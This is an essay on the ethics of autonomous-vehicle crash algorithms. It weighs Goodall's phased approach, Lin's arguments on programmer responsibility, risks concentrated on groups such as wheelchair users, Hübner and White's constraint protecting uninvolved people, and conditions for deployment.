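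They add that human drivers do not weigh risks in this way and mostly act on instinct, which is true in the last second before a crash. But before and after that second, people often take into account things that software has missed. A careful driver slows down outside a school when children are arriving, and an attentive driver who felt an impact would not have driven on as the Cruise car did.

Both arguments also judge the car as a whole, so a good overall result can obscure a bad omission. Suppose a fleet causes one injury a month because of a known omission, but still prevents a net 100 injuries a month compared with human drivers. If the company had to ground the fleet for a month to fix the fault, the return to human driving would add 100 injuries, which the repair would take more than eight years to offset. If the company can send out an update overnight, or make the cars more cautious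 until the update is ready, the fleet's benefits don't justify leaving the fault in place.

Goodall, who later argued for treating crashes as risk management, had earlier suggested an order in which to start. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, proposed three phases, each to begin when the technology is ready:

1. Cars follow rules that minimise overall damage. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on the rules and publish them. The rules contain only widely accepted ideas, such as that injury is better than death and property damage better than injury, and that vulnerable road users come first. A separate safety measure decides between options that the rules do not separate, perhaps starting from the values that medicine uses to allocate organs.
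2. A neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near misses. People score the possible actions without the time pressure of a real crash. The published rules stay in force as limits on what the network may choose.
3. The network also has to explain its decisions in ordinary language, so that people can find and correct its mistakes.

The car should "brake and evade" when the rules of the first phase conflict or do not apply. Goodall compares the process to the way parents enforce limits on a child who is still learning to think about morality.

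The order of the phases is the best part of the proposal, because it keeps learned behaviour inside limits that outsiders can read. However, the rules can conflict. If one option will certainly break a pedestrian's leg and another gives a driver a 5% chance of dying, the priority for vulnerable road users favours the second, while the preference for injury over death favours the first. "Brake and evade" also combines two actions that compete for the tyres' grip.

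Later work has not always kept to Goodall's limits. Mbrice and colleagues trained a network on human judgements, much as Goodall's second phase suggests, but their fixed safety rules made up only 30% of the reward, so the learned score could outweigh them. Goodall had also warned that a network trained on too narrow a range of cases could learn morals nobody intended. Mbrice and colleagues' network, which was trained on two people's judgements, never swerved left.

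Goodall's third phase may be the hardest to complete. Researchers can extract readable rules from a neural network, but as Goodall concedes, these rules do not represent every decision accurately. An explanation based on them could sound reasonable without being the real reason for what the car did.

### Choices made in advance and copied

A company that programs a car cannot excuse its decision as a split-second reaction, as a human driver in an emergency can. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) describes a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. A court is unlikely to convict a driver who reacted in an instant, without malice or negligence. Programmers make the same decision a year or more earlier and without time pressure, so Lin holds them responsible for deciding better than a surprised driver would.

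Lin illustrates this with a car that is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A pickup truck is about to hit it from behind, which would probably damage the car and might give its passenger whiplash. The software finds a safe way to avoid the collision by turning right. The truck then drives through the gap and kills some of the children.

This omission is realistic. The Munich planner and the one by Tolksdorf and his colleagues count only collisions that involve the car, so they would compare a small risk to the passenger from staying with almost no risk from leaving, and drive off. According to Lin, a programmer might be charged with premeditated homicide if they foresaw the result and with gross negligence if they did not.

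An incomplete criterion is a bigger problem when a whole fleet uses it. Suppose an omission from the criterion causes one injury every 20 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for sixty years covers 720,000 miles and would probably never encounter the problem. Over the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026, the same omission would cause 13 or 14 injuries. Once the company knows the rate, it can predict roughly how many people will be hurt, though not who they will be.

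Lin's choice between homicide and negligence is too harsh as a general rule. Carmakers fit airbags knowing that some will injure people who would otherwise have been fine, and governments set speed limits at which they know some people will die. Foreseeing deaths is not the same as intending them, and allowing them is negligent only if a reasonable precaution would have prevented them. Identical software also makes errors easier to correct than those of human drivers, because one update can fix a whole fleet, although updates can fail, as Waymo found with its school bus problem.

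For a utilitarian, thirteen injuries from one shared fault are no worse in themselves than thirteen from unrelated mistakes. But a company can look for the shared fault beforehand, so Lin's argument supports a stricter duty of care for companies than for drivers. It does not rule out every incomplete criterion.

### Who gains and who loses

A shared fault can also repeatedly harm the same group of people. Suppose driverless taxis reduce serious injuries in a city from 100 a year to 40, but injuries to wheelchair users rise from two to four because the perception system often misclassifies them. If the city keeps the taxis off the road for the year it takes to fix the fault, it accepts 60 more injuries in total to spare wheelchair users two. Someone who looks only at the total would let the taxis drive, but wheelchair users could object that they are being put at greater risk so that others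 can be safer.

The city has more than two options. It could limit the taxis' speed where the software is unreliable and keep most of the benefit. This is a better answer than the common one, that everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, so gains and losses even out over a lifetime. The common answer works for many omissions, but not for wheelchair users, who remain harder to detect than other pedestrians.

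Companies also have an interest in whom an omission favours. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that they must not program cars to put their own occupants systematically ahead of people in other vehicles, even though most buyers would prefer such cars. Lin suggests that occupants should perhaps bear more of the risk than others, because they bring the machine onto public roads. An error in a harm model can favour occupants just as a deliberate preference would. The Munich model overstates the danger to people in a car that hits a cyclist, and so gives them slightly too much weight, although its designers wanted to protect cyclists. Even under a ban on favouring passengers, this bias would go unnoticed unless someone tested what the software does.

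### Numbers that look complete

An incomplete criterion can also mislead the people who rely on it. The Midlands steering system's cost of 834 for hitting the barrier looks like a measurement of harm, but it leaves out seat belts and airbags. The label "utilitarian" can mislead too, as with the network whose answers carried that label but ignored the passengers. A judge or regulator might accept such an answer without asking what went into it.

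A manufacturer could also hide a preference for its own customers in a neural network. Goodall feared that outsiders would discover this preference only by analysing crashes over a long period.

Still, an explicit formula is easier to challenge than a driver's instinct. Anyone can recalculate the 834 and find the error in the published result. The danger of false authority is therefore mostly a reason to publish a formula's omissions and likely errors alongside it, and a poor reason to return to unwritten rules.

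### When the standard itself may be wrong

All of these problems are failures to apply the utilitarian standard fully or fairly, so a utilitarian would want to correct them. Some critics object to the standard itself and think it would be wrong for a car to always minimise total harm, even if its sensors were perfect.

Hübner and White (2018) make this case in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, in response to an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Gogoll and Müller think that self-interested people should want a law that makes every car minimise harm, because without it everyone would choose a car that puts its own occupants first, and all would be less safe. Like the German commission, they reason from the position of people who do not yet know whom a crash will endanger, since minimising harm gives such people the best chance of escaping injury.

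Hübner and White reply that the same reasoning would justify the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris. Everyone receives a number. Whenever two or more patients need different organs and none are available, a computer draws a healthy person's number, and doctors kill that person and give the organs to the patients. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, yet almost everyone finds the scheme monstrous. Hübner and White conclude that minimising harm leaves out a moral difference between people already involved in a danger and people who are not.

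They offer two ways to distinguish involved from uninvolved people. One uses Foot's distinction between the duty not to injure and the duty to help. People are uninvolved if they would be unharmed without any action by the car, and they have a right not to be harmed by it. People already in the car's path have only a weaker right to be saved.

The other version comes from a 1976 article by Thomson, in which a trolley threatens five railway workers who know the danger and receive extra pay for it. Someone is having a picnic on the side track after the mayor invited them and assured them it was safe. Thomson thought the mayor must not turn the trolley towards the picnicker, who has the stronger claim. On this version, people are uninvolved if they can reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not chosen to take part in traffic.

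The two versions disagree about some ordinary cases:

| Person | By the right not to be harmed | By the strength of their claim |
|---|---|---|
| Guest in a roadside café, whom the car would hit only by swerving | Uninvolved | Uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane, whom the car would hit only by swerving | Uninvolved | Involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, towards whom the car is already skidding | Involved | Uninvolved |
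| Pedestrian crossing the road in the car's path | Involved | Involved |

Hübner and White do not choose between the versions or write a rule for programmers. They want to keep harm minimisation among the people involved and add a constraint that protects everyone else. One way to write this is

$$\min_{u} \sum_i R_i(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_j(u) \le R_j(u_0) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every uninvolved person } j$$

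where *R*<sub>*i*</sub>(*u*) is the risk to person *i* on trajectory *u*, *u*<sub>0</sub> is what the car would do without a special manoeuvre, and *ε* is a small tolerance, needed because almost every movement changes someone's risk a little. In the example of the truck heading for a car with five passengers, swerving onto the pavement raises the elderly man's risk of death from zero to 0.9, so the constraint rules it out, at a price of 1.6 expected deaths.

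A large weight against driving on pavements would not always keep the car off them. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), the planner normally avoids areas that traffic rules forbid because they carry high penalties, but it can lower these penalties temporarily when it needs a new path. If engineers protected pavements this way, the car could still drive onto one when enough people were in danger.

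The constraint also has problems. If *ε* is 0.001, it allows a swerve that adds exactly this risk for each of 200 people at a street market, which amounts to 0.2 expected deaths, but forbids one that adds a risk of 0.002 for a single person, even if it would save five. The rights version also needs a definition of *u*<sub>0</sub>, and it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for software that chooses a new trajectory many times a second. On a bend, for example, a car that kept its wheels straight would leave the road.

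Utilitarians can also appeal to Foot, who thought that the tram driver faces only duties not to injure and should therefore injure as few people as possible. Hübner and White reply that the algorithm's designer is more like Thomson's bystander than like the driver. This comparison is doubtful, because the manufacturer built the machine that threatens everyone and put it on the road. The version based on claims does not depend on the comparison and is stronger.

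The survival lottery also differs from a crash because the doctors need the healthy person's organs, so they use that person's death to save the others. When a car swerves towards the man on the pavement, its passengers would be just as safe if he jumped clear. People may find the lottery revolting because it uses someone, in which case their revulsion is weak evidence about whether swerving is wrong.

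A more basic utilitarian reply is that obeying the constraint fails to respect the people who are left to die. Railton writes that consequentialists have their own idea of respect, which gives everyone's good an equal claim on us. For each harmful act that a defender of rights condemns, a consequentialist can point to people who suffered because someone respected a right. The five passengers might ask why the old man's position on the pavement should count for more than their five lives.

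Many utilitarians could still accept the constraint as a decision procedure. People need to feel safe on pavements, a car's predictions about a swerve are often wrong, and Hübner and White are probably right that other drivers can predict a car with fixed limits more easily than one that recalculates everything. But utilitarian support for the constraint depends on these facts. If it were certain that a swerve would kill one bystander and save five people, and the rule had no wider benefits, a utilitarian would drop the constraint, while Hübner and White would keep it. Surveys have not settled which view the public shares, and Hübner and White admit that they have no direct evidence, because existing studies do not clearly separate involved people from uninvolved ones.

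### Conditions for acceptable use

People who disagree about the standard can still agree on some conditions for deploying cars that use an incomplete criterion, though often for different reasons.

Lin would insist on disclosing what the criterion leaves out, because people cannot consent to a risk they do not know about. He imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus carrying 28 children and a driver. If a collision would give each of the 30 people, including the car's passenger, a one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is ten. Driving off the cliff would kill only the passenger. Lin accepts that this sacrifice might be right, but objects to a machine making it when the passenger never knew it was possible. Goodall wants open standards so that manufacturers cannot build in too much protection for their customers, and Callahan regards openness about failures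 as a minimum.

Utilitarians are not committed in principle to making a criterion public. Railton rejects the idea that a true moral theory must be one that people can always teach publicly, because teaching a theory, like any other act, has consequences. Disclosure can do harm, for instance if drivers cut in front of a car because they know it will always yield. *Driving on autopilot* lists consistency, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers as aims that may be incompatible. In practice, secrecy is likely to backfire on a company that expects crashes, as it did on Cruise, and publication lets outsiders find errors that the designers missed. A utilitarian should therefore usually support publishing what a criterion leaves out, while perhaps giving some technical details only to regulators.

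**Self-driving cars should not foreseeably make any group less safe.** Hübner and White's argument supports this condition at least for people outside traffic, and the wheelchair users in the example above would have good reason to demand it. The German commission went further and required programming to reduce every road user's risk equally. A strict utilitarian would reject the condition as an absolute limit, because it could keep a car that prevents many injuries off the road to avoid a few. But they could accept it as a warning sign, since if one group becomes less safe while everyone else becomes safer, the cause is probably a fault that the company can repair. Either way, companies would have to record injuries by group to foresee whether any group will become less safe.

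A safe default of braking in the lane should attract the widest support. It suits utilitarians when estimates are unreliable, and it suits Hübner and White because it seldom brings new people into danger. Lin warns that hard braking can itself be dangerous on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind, so the default needs exceptions. It also can't replace further planning. Nyholm calls it "deeply irresponsible" to prepare only for crashes in which the best action is obvious and hope that other crashes will be rare.

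Utilitarians should be the strongest supporters of a duty to revise the criterion, because an uncorrected fault goes on hurting people for as long as the fleet drives. Goodall's phased approach depends on such revision, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights open for a social consensus that later research can change. For Hübner and White, however, the revision would have to add protection for uninvolved people as well as better sensors and harm models.

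The duty becomes stricter after a crash has exposed an omission. Until then, a company may be able to say truthfully that nobody had thought of the missing factor. Afterwards, the company could have expected any further injury from the same cause, so it needs a specific reason to leave the software unchanged, such as evidence that the available repair would hurt more people than the fault.
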